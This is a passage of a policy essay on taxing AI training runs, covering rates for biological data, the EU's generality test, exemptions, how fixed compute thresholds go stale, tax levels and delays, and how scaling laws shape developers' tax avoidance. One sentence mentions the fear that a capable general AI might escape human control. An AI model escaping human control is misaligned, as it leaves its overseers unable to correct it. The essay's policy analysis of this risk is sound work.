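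Someone must also revise the rates when a type of data turns out to be more or less dangerous than expected. Sammet and Wale suggest that an international body could oversee the changes. A legislature would probably act too slowly, and an agency would face pressure from every industry that wanted a lower rate. Whoever revises the rates should fix the rate for a training run on the day it starts, so that developers know what they will owe. The public would then bear the risk if the authority discovered a danger during the run. If a rate is too high, researchers who use that type of data pay too much tax, and a small scientific field is less able than a large company to get the rate corrected.

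### Biological sequences

The United States has already applied a stricter rule to one type of data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) identifies President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as the first real example of a compute threshold. The order required developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn) notes that both thresholds were meant to be temporary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had replaced them.

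A model that can predict the effect of a change to a gene or protein can help doctors identify cancer-causing mutations and help chemists design drugs, but the same ability could help someone make a virus more contagious or a toxin harder to treat. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used Evo models to design new viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Such viruses could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but a similar method applied to viruses that infect people could be catastrophic. Because of this risk, the developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data.

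Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is 22 times the order's threshold for biological models but only a forty-fifth of its general threshold. A lower threshold for biology therefore covers models that a general rule would miss, but it is harder to say how much lower it should be. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology, which took effect in the same month that Trump revoked the order, prohibits certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if they used mainly biological sequences. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, the order treated biological data as a thousand times more sensitive than other data, while the Treasury rule treats it as ten times more sensitive.

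This difference changes how many developers must file under a reporting rule, but it could change a tax bill by a factor of a hundred. The tax on Evo 2 before any allowance would be $1.9 billion at ten times the ordinary compute rate and $190 billion at a thousand times. Either would end work on genome models at non-profit laboratories. A threshold only marks where scrutiny begins, so it gives little guidance on how much to charge.

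Computing may also not measure danger in biology at all. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, distinguish specialized tools, such as AlphaFold, from language models trained on many biological sequences. Researchers have not firmly established that more computing makes the specialized tools more capable, and data quality matters much more for them than for general-purpose models. These tools also need about 100 times less computing, so a threshold low enough to include them would apply to a great many laboratories. Heim and Koessler think a threshold could make more sense for the language models, but find the evidence thin there too.

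A rate for biological data also cannot separate dangerous sequences from the rest. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 is about 30,000 letters long. A million such genomes would fill 30 gigabytes, or 0.3 percent of Evo 2's data. At the 2023 rate, including them in Evo 2's training would add about $150,000 to a bill of $47 million. A higher rate for all biological data would fall almost entirely on sequences from bacteria, plants and animals, and the developer would still pay very little extra to include the viruses. Cancer researchers would pay most of the misdirected tax, and the public would still be exposed to the risk. If governments want to discourage training on particular viruses, they should restrict those sequences directly.

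### The EU's test of generality

EU law tries to sort models by how many different things they can do, rather than sorting data. The European Commission usually counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can produce text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video. But a model that passes this test is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that fails it may still be general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

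The guidelines give examples of models that took 10²⁴ operations to train but fall outside the rules. At the rate used above, a compute tax on each would be $85 million before any allowance.

| The model's only task | Can it produce language, or images or video from text? | Why it falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling weather or physical systems | no | wrong kind of output |
| Playing chess or video games | no | wrong kind of output |
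| Turning speech into text | yes | too narrow |
| Reading text aloud | yes | too narrow |
| Writing songs from prompts and lyrics | yes, because it sings | too narrow |
| Making sound effects | yes, but the speech is poor | too narrow |

The weather and chess models are easy cases, since an official can see that they don't produce language. The others require judgment about what counts as a narrow set of tasks. A transcription model that can also translate does two things, and one that can also summarize a meeting and answer questions about it is close to a chatbot. The Commission may eventually use standard tests of ability to decide such cases. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation, and they prefer clear criteria. Their objection is stronger for a tax than for a reporting rule, because tens of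 millions of dollars could depend on how a model is classified.

The test works well as a filter for the product formula on the systems in the first table. It exempts GraphCast, Aurora, AlphaFold and recommendation systems that only rank posts because they don't produce language, and the n-gram system because it used far too little computing. However, it would also exempt Evo 2 because it produces DNA sequences. The test fits the fear that a very capable general AI might escape human control, but it leaves out specialized systems that someone could misuse, and the public bears the risk if a model is wrongly exempted. When California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as large general ones, or more so.

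When a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer bears the burden, as the EU's procedure for its most advanced models shows. A developer whose model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations can argue that it poses no systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the developer must meet all the extra obligations while the Commission considers the case. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that if the Commission accepts the argument, these obligations end when it informs the developer of its decision. The developer isn't compensated for the work it has already done to meet them.

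A tax could be gentler because a government can refund it with interest, but a university that had to pay $85 million while it waited for the authority's decision might still have to abandon the project. It would be better to let developers of models that clearly produce no language postpone payment until the decision, and to require a guarantee from other developers.

### Exemption by purpose

A simpler idea is to exempt work with a good purpose, such as medical research or weather forecasting. This would help Aurora and could cover a useful genome model that a type rate would make too expensive, but a developer's purpose doesn't limit what the model can do. A company could train a large language model on the whole internet "for medicine", and the model would also be able to write computer viruses. Someone else could use a genome model trained to find cancer mutations to study pathogens.

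Lawmakers also disagree about which purposes are safe. A law that Colorado passed in 2024 defined an AI system as high-risk if it played a substantial part in important decisions in fields such as health care and education. Most people would put those same fields high on a list for tax exemption. A government could consistently do both, since Colorado's lawmakers were concerned about unfair treatment of patients and students, not catastrophes, but it would then be subsidizing systems that it also considered high-risk.

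Governments could limit abuse of exemptions the way many countries do with farm diesel, which they tax at a lower rate and dye so that they can identify and fine drivers who use it on the road. An AI developer could owe the full tax, with interest, as soon as it used an exempt model for anything other than its exempt purpose. This would work against a developer that openly sold the model as a chatbot, but not against one that used it in secret or published the parameters for anyone to download and adapt.

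Under this kind of exemption, most errors would favor developers, because they choose how to describe their projects and the authority would have to prove them wrong. The public would bear the risk from any dangerous model that was wrongly exempted, and honest companies would have to compete with rivals that paid no tax. Harmless projects would be wrongly taxed only if lawmakers forgot to list them, which is most likely for kinds of research that nobody had thought of when the law was written.

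### Clearance before training

An authority could instead decide whether to exempt a project before training begins. Customs authorities similarly give importers binding rulings on how they will classify a product. A developer would describe the model's size, data and intended output, and if the authority approved, could start the run without fear of a large bill.

The main drawback is delay. Aurora's training took two and a half weeks, so even a 60-day review would take more than three times as long as the run. But only projects above the allowance would need to apply, and under a compute tax with an allowance of $100 million, that would be one of the six systems in the first table. If the authority missed its deadline, the law could grant a provisional exemption, which would leave the public with the risk from slow reviews, or make developers wait, which would put the burden of the delay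 on them. A provisional exemption seems right for a weather model but not for a model trained on viruses.

The authority also has to decide on clearance before it can test the model. Heim and Koessler point out that developers can evaluate a model's abilities only during or after training, and that forecasts of those abilities are unreliable. Clearance should therefore depend on things the developer controls, such as the training data and the model's type of output. If the developer changed either, it would owe the tax.

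This would suit biology better than a type rate, because the authority could check which sequences were in the data. It could exempt a model like Evo 2 on condition that the developer left out viruses that infect people. But the Arc Institute has published Evo 2's parameters, so anyone can download the model and train it further on those viruses. The condition would have to apply to later developers too, but many would do too little training to owe any tax, so they would have no reason to ask for clearance.

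## Does size track danger, and where should the threshold and rate be set?

A compute tax would spare most weather models and recommendation systems because they need little computing. It would also spare dangerous language models if they needed equally little. Heim and Koessler link computing to danger in several steps. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Lower loss usually comes with better performance on real tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. These links are inexact. For example, some abilities appear suddenly while the loss falls gradually, and the damage also depends on how well society can defend itself.

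### Evidence that size still matters

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the largest training run on record, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data. *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that when the model was released in September 2026, it also had the highest score, 166, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Size may also explain some of the unusually strong results of Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd infers from the model's price that it is about five times larger than its predecessors, but also considers other explanations.

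Better algorithms may help large training runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as computing grows. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between parameters and data. According to the paper's figures, as given in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a developer that stays small to avoid tax will miss much of the benefit of new algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency improves only about half as fast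 for someone who never uses more than 10¹⁸ operations. But these estimates rest on the 2025 paper's experiments, which stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

### Evidence that the link is loosening

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and Epoch AI listed it as the largest known run at the time. It scored 147.4 on the index, while GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 as the smaller model and mentions a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked its rivals' better algorithms. GPT-6 Astra scored about 19 points more than Grok 4 with less than twice the computing. For comparison, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the difference between GPT-5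 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. Extra computing probably explains only part of the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its earlier GPT-4.5 but did better on a range of tests, including one with PhD-level science questions.

Better algorithms and data can make a model more capable without more training compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. Both took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can save even more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute.

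Reinforcement learning is another reason. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that a model's loss after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, does not reflect anything it learns from reinforcement learning afterward. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was responding to a suggestion from OpenAI that developers use this loss to pace their work. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

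| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but o1 and o3 both scored higher. A tax on pretraining alone would miss the difference between GPT-4o and o1. A tax on all training would reflect some of that difference, but not in proportion to its size. If reinforcement learning made up 20 percent of o1's training compute, as later training did for DeepSeek-R1, o1 would be taxed only a quarter more than GPT-4o.

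Models can also do better by computing for longer before they answer, which a tax on training doesn't charge for. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time developers expanded both reinforcement learning and the computing models do before answering. Because the two happened together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

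Anthropic has released strong models trained with much less computing than OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as stating that its frontier models mostly took no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning, and often "considerably less". A reply points out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more. A tax with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. Training compute remains a reasonable guide to which of this year's models deserve attention, but the same number of operations produces a different level of capability each year.

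### How fast a fixed threshold goes stale

To measure how quickly algorithms and data improve, researchers can choose a level of test performance and look for successive models that reach it with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this as a check on a more elaborate statistical estimate. The results vary widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report* cites a study from 2024 that found a two- to sixfold improvement per year.
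- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that imply a halving of the necessary computing every six to eight months, which is about three- to fourfold per year.
- Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets the figure in its title from a weighted average. In a discussion of the estimate, its author prefers the lower median, which outliers such as Grok affect less.

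Meanwhile, the largest runs have grown about fivefold per year since 2020. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations when the largest run is that size. The table shows what happens over the next three years if both trends continue.

| Years later | Largest run | Computing needed to match the original largest model, if efficiency improves 3× a year | The same, if efficiency improves 10× a year |
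|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

After three years, the largest run is 125 times the threshold, so the threshold no longer singles out the frontier. But a developer can now match the original model with between 1/27 and 1/1,000 of the threshold compute and owe nothing. Epoch AI has tracked the first problem in real models. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model it estimates at over 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above that size by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

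A government that wants to tax frontier models has to raise the threshold about fivefold a year, while one that wants to tax a fixed level of ability has to lower it three- to tenfold a year. Heim and Koessler give other reasons to raise it. Universities and small companies will cross a fixed threshold as chips get cheaper, and regulators may find that models above it are safer than they feared or that society has become better at coping with attacks. But a government that raises the threshold only because more organizations can afford to cross it accepts more risk, because cheaper chips do not make a model of a given size safer.

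The tax would do little to slow improvements in algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Experiments that small would fall within any plausible tax-free allowance.

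### Should the tax rise faster than the run?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in 2023 for a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with parameters, data and computing. He wanted developers to use small models for everyday work and to think hard before training a very large one. Under a proportional tax, one run of 10²⁷ operations is taxed as much as ten runs of 10²⁶. If the large run is more dangerous than the ten small ones together, it should be taxed more. A tax that rises with the square of the amount of computing would charge ten times as much for the large run as for the ten small ones combined.

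Sammet and Wale considered such convex functions but preferred linear ones. In their example, the government has worked out how many parameters a dangerous general AI would need and has set the tax on a model of that size at $1 trillion, which nobody can pay. Someone then finds a way to build it with half the parameters and the same data. A linear tax would fall to $500 billion, which is still more than anyone can pay, but they warn that a steep enough convex tax could fall by a factor of a million.

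The result depends on how steep the curve is:

| The tax rises in proportion to | Tax after the discovery |
|---|---|
| parameters | $500 billion |
| the square of parameters | $250 billion |
| the 10th power of parameters | about $1 billion |
| the 20th power of parameters | about $1 million |

The example therefore rules out only very steep curves. A tax based on the square of the computing would still be $250 billion, enough to stop the run. But discoveries keep coming, and each one cuts a steeper tax by a larger proportion. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a $1 trillion tax on training a model of a given ability falls to about $111 billion in two years if it is proportional to computing, and to about $12 billion if it is based on the square. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the proportional tax falls to $10 billion and the squared tax to $100 million over the same period.

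A proportional tax also rises steeply with a model's ability. In simple models of AI progress, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about the same amount of ability. On that assumption, each further step of ability is taxed ten times as much as the last. Mowshowitz's aim is sound, but a proportional compute tax achieves much of it and depends less on knowing in advance how large a dangerous model has to be.

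### An allowance or a step?

A proportional tax can either exempt the computing below the threshold (an allowance) or tax the whole run once it crosses the threshold (a step), which makes the bill jump. The table compares the two at a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a rate of $1 billion per 10²⁶ operations. The last column shows a tax on the square of the computing, with no threshold and a rate set to match the step's bill for GPT-6 Astra.

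| Training run (operations) | Allowance | Step | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 × 10²⁶ | $0 | $0 | $104 million |
| 1.01 × 10²⁶ | $10 million | $1.01 billion | $109 million |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $1 billion | $2 billion | $426 million |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ (GPT-6 Astra) | $8.4 billion | $9.4 billion | $9.4 billion |

A step discourages training runs in a range of sizes just above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and each further 10²⁶ would earn a developer $2 billion after the cost of computing. With an allowance, the developer would pay $1 billion in tax on each further 10²⁶, so it would carry on. With a step, going from 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would earn $1 billion but add $1.5 billion in tax, because the tax would apply to the whole run. The developer would therefore stop at the threshold unless it could go above 2 × 10²⁶ operations, where the extra earnings exceed the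 tax.

The evidence doesn't show that danger begins at 10²⁶ operations or at any other particular count, so the authority can't rely on this gap as a safety margin. Developers who stopped just short of the threshold would also have a strong incentive to make their models as capable as possible by other means. A step also makes accurate measurement more important, since a 2 percent difference in the count can change the tax by $1 billion.

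An allowance also does less harm than a step if the government is a year or two late in updating the threshold. If the largest runs have grown to 10²⁷ operations and the threshold is still 10²⁶, a university that trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ owes $100 million under an allowance and $1.1 billion under a step. Most universities still couldn't pay $100 million, so the government would have to revise the allowance from time to time.

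### Does the first model do more harm than the tenth?

James Lester, commenting on Sammet and Wale's proposal, questioned the comparison with a carbon tax. A thousand drivers do about a thousand times as much harm to the climate as one, so each should pay the same rate. In AI, Lester argued, most of the harm comes from the first company to train a model more powerful than any before, and companies that later train similar or weaker models add less. Once GPT-5 exists, he argued, charging $1 billion for a model like the original ChatGPT would do nothing for safety. On this view, the harm depends on a model's size relative to the frontier, and a tax on absolute size mostly charges the wrong companies.

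The objection is strong if the worry is a race toward more powerful AI. A company that repeats what others have done doesn't show that a new ability is possible, and it puts little pressure on the leader to go faster.

The argument is weaker if the worry is misuse. The first developer may keep a powerful model behind safeguards and block users who try to make weapons with it. If a later developer publishes a similar model for anyone to download, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best downloadable models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. This short gap also reduces the first developer's share of the blame, because if a rival would have reached the same level four months later anyway, the first developer only brought the danger forward by that much.

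A model's size relative to the frontier can also differ from its ability relative to the frontier. A company with better algorithms could train a model a third the size of the largest one and still surpass it. Under any threshold based on size, that company would count as an imitator, even though it would be a leader under Lester's principle.

### What happens when a rival trains a larger model?

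Lester suggested a moving threshold. For example, any new model with at least 30 percent as many parameters as the most advanced model would pay a levy proportional to how far it exceeded the threshold.

Parameters would be a bad choice of measure. Meta's recommendation system of 2021 had 12 trillion, and if it counted as the frontier, the threshold would be 3.6 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B would both owe nothing. Restricting the rule to language models would help, but a developer could still raise the line with a mixture-of-experts model that has a huge number of parameters and takes little computing to train. The rule works better with training compute:

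Tax = r × max(C − 0.3 × F, 0)

C is the number of operations in the new run, F is the number in the largest run so far, and r is the rate. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest run, the threshold is about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. At $1 billion per 10²⁶ operations above the threshold, a company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations owes about $2.2 billion. If a rival first trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold rises to 6 × 10²⁶ and the company owes nothing for the same run.

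If Lester is right about harm, this is partly justified, because the second company's model is now well behind the frontier. The rule rewards waiting and makes the leader pay, which should slow the race. But the company's bill depends on its rivals' training runs, which it doesn't control and may not know about, so it would want to delay paying, or delay its own run, until it learned what they had done. Also, a model dangerous enough to justify a $2.2 billion tax doesn't become harmless because a larger one is trained the next day.

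The rule can even reward a developer for training a larger model, which the tax is meant to discourage. Suppose a developer plans ten runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations each and owes $21.8 billion in total. If it first trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ operations, it pays $17.2 billion in tax on that run and nothing on the other ten. The extra computing might cost about $2 billion. After that expense, the developer still saves more than $2 billion and has the largest model in the world.

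Two changes would remove most of these problems. The authority could set the threshold once a year from the previous year's largest run, so that a rival's run would not change anyone's bill in the current year. It could also exclude a developer's own runs when calculating that developer's threshold. A company could still postpone a run until January, but the tax would then at least have caused some delay.

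Heim and Koessler discuss similar thresholds that would move automatically, such as one set at a tenth of the largest run. They would still let regulators intervene, since new evidence about danger wouldn't move the threshold automatically. The authority would also need confidential reports from developers to know the size of the largest run. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate.

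A moving threshold seems less useful for a tax than for a rule that applies in full to every model above the line. A proportional tax already charges about five times as much for a run five times as large, so frontier developers pay the most even if the allowance stays low. If the government set a modest allowance and reviewed it every year, without automatically linking it to the largest run, the tax would also cover imitators, whose models matter for the risk of misuse.

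### What rate would deter anyone today?

Sammet and Wale's $1 billion tax on GPT-3 was 200 times their estimate of the run's cost, mostly because of the 45-terabyte figure. At the equivalent compute rate of $85 million per 10²⁴ operations, the tax on GPT-3 would be $27 million, or about five times the cost. At the same rate, the tax on GPT-6 Astra would be $80 billion.

What GPT-6 Astra cost to train is uncertain. Heim and Koessler put a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, which would make it about $660 million. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

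Cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The run would cost about $2.1 billion with the chip they assume, at 25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour. Newer chips do more computation per dollar. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, shortly before GPT-6 Astra, and puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. For GPT-6 Astra, $1 billion is a reasonable round figure.

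A tax of 200 times that would be $200 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). No developer could pay almost twice that on one run, so the tax would effectively be a ban.

A tax equal to the cost of the run would have the opposite problem of being too low. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $1 billion is about nine days' spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of released models. Final runs took about 23 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI could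 have paid a tax equal to the cost of its final runs by cutting its other research computing by 11 percent. A tax that also covered experiments would be several times larger, though probably not ten times, because experiments use chips less efficiently and so perform fewer operations per dollar.

A tax of ten times the cost, or $10 billion, would be hard to ignore, since it is a fifth of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to computing for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*. Some developers might still pay it. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors it expected to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years. Investors who accept losses that large may also accept a $10 billion tax if they think the next model will bring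 in much more.

One way to judge a rate is by how long it would delay progress. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for a run and the tax on it. If the tax is k times the cost of computing, the budget buys 1 / (1 + k) as much computing. Without the tax, computing grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves by a factor of a, so the developer reaches any given level of ability later by this many years:

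Delay = log(1 + k) / log(5 × a)

| Tax as a multiple of computing cost | Tax on a $1 billion run | Delay if efficiency improves 3× a year | Delay if efficiency improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $100 million | 13 days | 9 days |
| 1 | $1 billion | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10 | $10 billion | 11 months | 7 months |
| 200 | $200 billion | 23 months | 16 months |

These are one-time delays, after which progress continues at the old pace. They would be shorter if developers raised more money to cover the tax, and longer if the tax scared investors away. The returns also diminish quickly, since raising the tax twentyfold, from 10 to 200 times the cost, only about doubles the delay.

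In principle, a Pigouvian tax should equal the expected harm, but nobody can measure the probability of disaster from a training run well enough to calculate it. If a run has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the tax should be $1 billion. If the chance is one in 100, it should be $100 billion. The government would instead have to decide how much delay it wants and how much lost benefit it will accept. A rate of about $10 million per 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times today's cost of computing, is a plausible starting point for a government that wants to slow the largest runs without banning them.

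The effect of a fixed rate would change every year. The largest runs grow fivefold a year, but Epoch AI finds that their cost has risen only 2.4-fold a year since 2016, because computing keeps getting cheaper. If the tax on the largest run started at ten times the run's cost, it would be about 21 times the cost after one year and 43 times after two. Over those two years, the tax on a model of fixed ability would fall to between a ninth and a hundredth of its original amount. To keep that tax constant, the government would have to raise the rate three- to tenfold every year, and the tax on the largest run would then grow 15- to 50-fold a year.

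## How would developers change their models to pay less?

The tax bills calculated so far assume that developers would keep building the same models after the tax began. But they would change their designs, in ways that depend on what the tax measured. A change achieves the tax's aim if the developer gets a less capable model, or gets a capable one later, but it only avoids tax if the developer gets an equally capable model and pays less.

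### Engines and hulls

From 1921, British car owners paid £1 a year for each unit of "tax horsepower":

Tax horsepower = (bore in inches)² × number of cylinders / 2.5

The bore is the width of a cylinder. The formula left out the stroke, the distance the piston travels, which also affects an engine's power. Making each cylinder 10 percent narrower and 23 percent longer kept the volume the same and cut the tax by 19 percent. British manufacturers built engines with narrow cylinders and long strokes for a generation, and by the 1930s a car rated at ten horsepower could produce about thirty. The owner of a Ford Model T, an American car with wide cylinders, paid £23 a year in tax, compared with £8 for an Austin Seven. Parliament replaced the formula with a flat charge in the late 1940s.

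Something similar happened with British merchant ships. Under a rule of 1773, officials calculated a ship's tonnage, which determined the dues its owner paid, from its length and breadth, assuming that the depth was half the breadth. A ship 100 feet long and 25 feet wide came to about 283 tons. If the builder narrowed it to 20 feet and deepened it to keep the same space inside, the calculated tonnage fell to about 187. Many merchant ships became narrow, deep and awkward to sail. In 1854, Parliament switched to measuring the space inside the hull, so this change of shape no longer reduced a ship's tonnage.

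A tax on parameters alone has the same weakness as tax horsepower, because a developer can make up for a smaller model by training it on more data. A formula gives an estimate of how much more data the smaller model needs.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

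Loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (P in the product formula) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little training. Both shrink at a slowing rate as the model and the data grow.

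Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that most large models of the time had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computing as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on a broad test of knowledge, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. A flat fee per byte would be nearly five times as high for Chinchilla as for Gopher, while a parameter tax would be a quarter as high. Under the product formula, Chinchilla's bill would be about 17 percent higher.

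The original constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colors of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The first set of constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

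Loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

and it implies a ratio of about 20. The uncertainty is still large. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter would be consistent with the data.

### The cheapest way to reach a given loss

Suppose a developer wants a certain loss and pays for computing and a fee on data. Its total cost is

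Cost = cND + tD

where c is the cost of computing per parameter and token, and t is the fee per token. If the developer adds 1 percent more parameters, the cost rises by 1 percent of cND and the loss falls by about 1 percent of αA·N^(−α). If it adds 1 percent more data, the cost rises by 1 percent of cND + tD and the loss falls by about 1 percent of βB·D^(−β). In the cheapest design, the last dollar spent on parameters must reduce the loss by as much as the last dollar spent on data. Otherwise, the developer could save money by shifting from one to the other. So

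αA·N^(−α) / βB·D^(−β) = cND / (cND + tD)

Without a fee, the right side is 1. A fee on data makes it smaller, so the left side has to shrink too, which means more parameters and less data. A parameter tax of s dollars per parameter changes the right side to (cND + sN) / cND, which is greater than 1, and pushes the developer toward a smaller model and more data. A tax on the product, at g dollars per parameter and token, changes the cost to (c + g)ND. This raises the cost of adding parameters and the cost of adding data by the same proportion, so the right side stays at 1 and the developer has no reason to change the design.

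The table assumes that computing costs about $1 million per 10²⁴ operations. Without a tax, the cheapest way to reach a loss of 1.958 is to train 100 billion parameters on 1.81 trillion tokens. Each tax is set so that the tax on this design would be ten times its computing cost, or $10.9 million. The developer then picks the design that reaches the same loss at the lowest total cost, including tax.

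| Tax | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Cost of computing | Tax paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 billion | 1.81 trillion | 18 | $1.1 million | $0 |
| Flat byte fee, $1,500 per gigabyte | 579 billion | 0.62 trillion | 1.1 | $2.2 million | $3.7 million |
| Parameter tax, about a hundredth of a cent each | 34 billion | 10.4 trillion | 301 | $2.1 million | $3.7 million |
| Product tax, $10 million per 10²⁴ operations | 100 billion | 1.81 trillion | 18 | $1.1 million | $10.9 million |

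Under the first two taxes, the developer avoids about two-thirds of the bill and gets a model that predicts text just as well. But the developer also uses twice as much computing as before, even though the taxes are meant to slow AI down. The flat fee would push developers back to designs like GPT-3, which had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. The parameter tax may be worse for safety, since a 34-billion-parameter model can run on a single large chip if someone steals or publishes it, while a 579-billion-parameter model can't.

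As intended, the product tax makes the developer either pay or accept a weaker model. If its budget for computing and tax together is still the original $1.1 million, it can afford a model with about 29 billion parameters trained on 560 billion tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters is still about 19, but the loss rises to 2.03. The same holds for any tax that depends only on the product, including one on its square.

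These figures are less certain than the directions. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than formulas fitted at ordinary ratios predicted. A developer would therefore save less by shrinking its model than the table suggests. Both substitutions also have limits. By the corrected formula, a model would need at least about 15 billion parameters to reach a loss of 1.958, however much data it was trained on, and at least about 250 billion tokens, however large it was.

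### When a product tax does change the design

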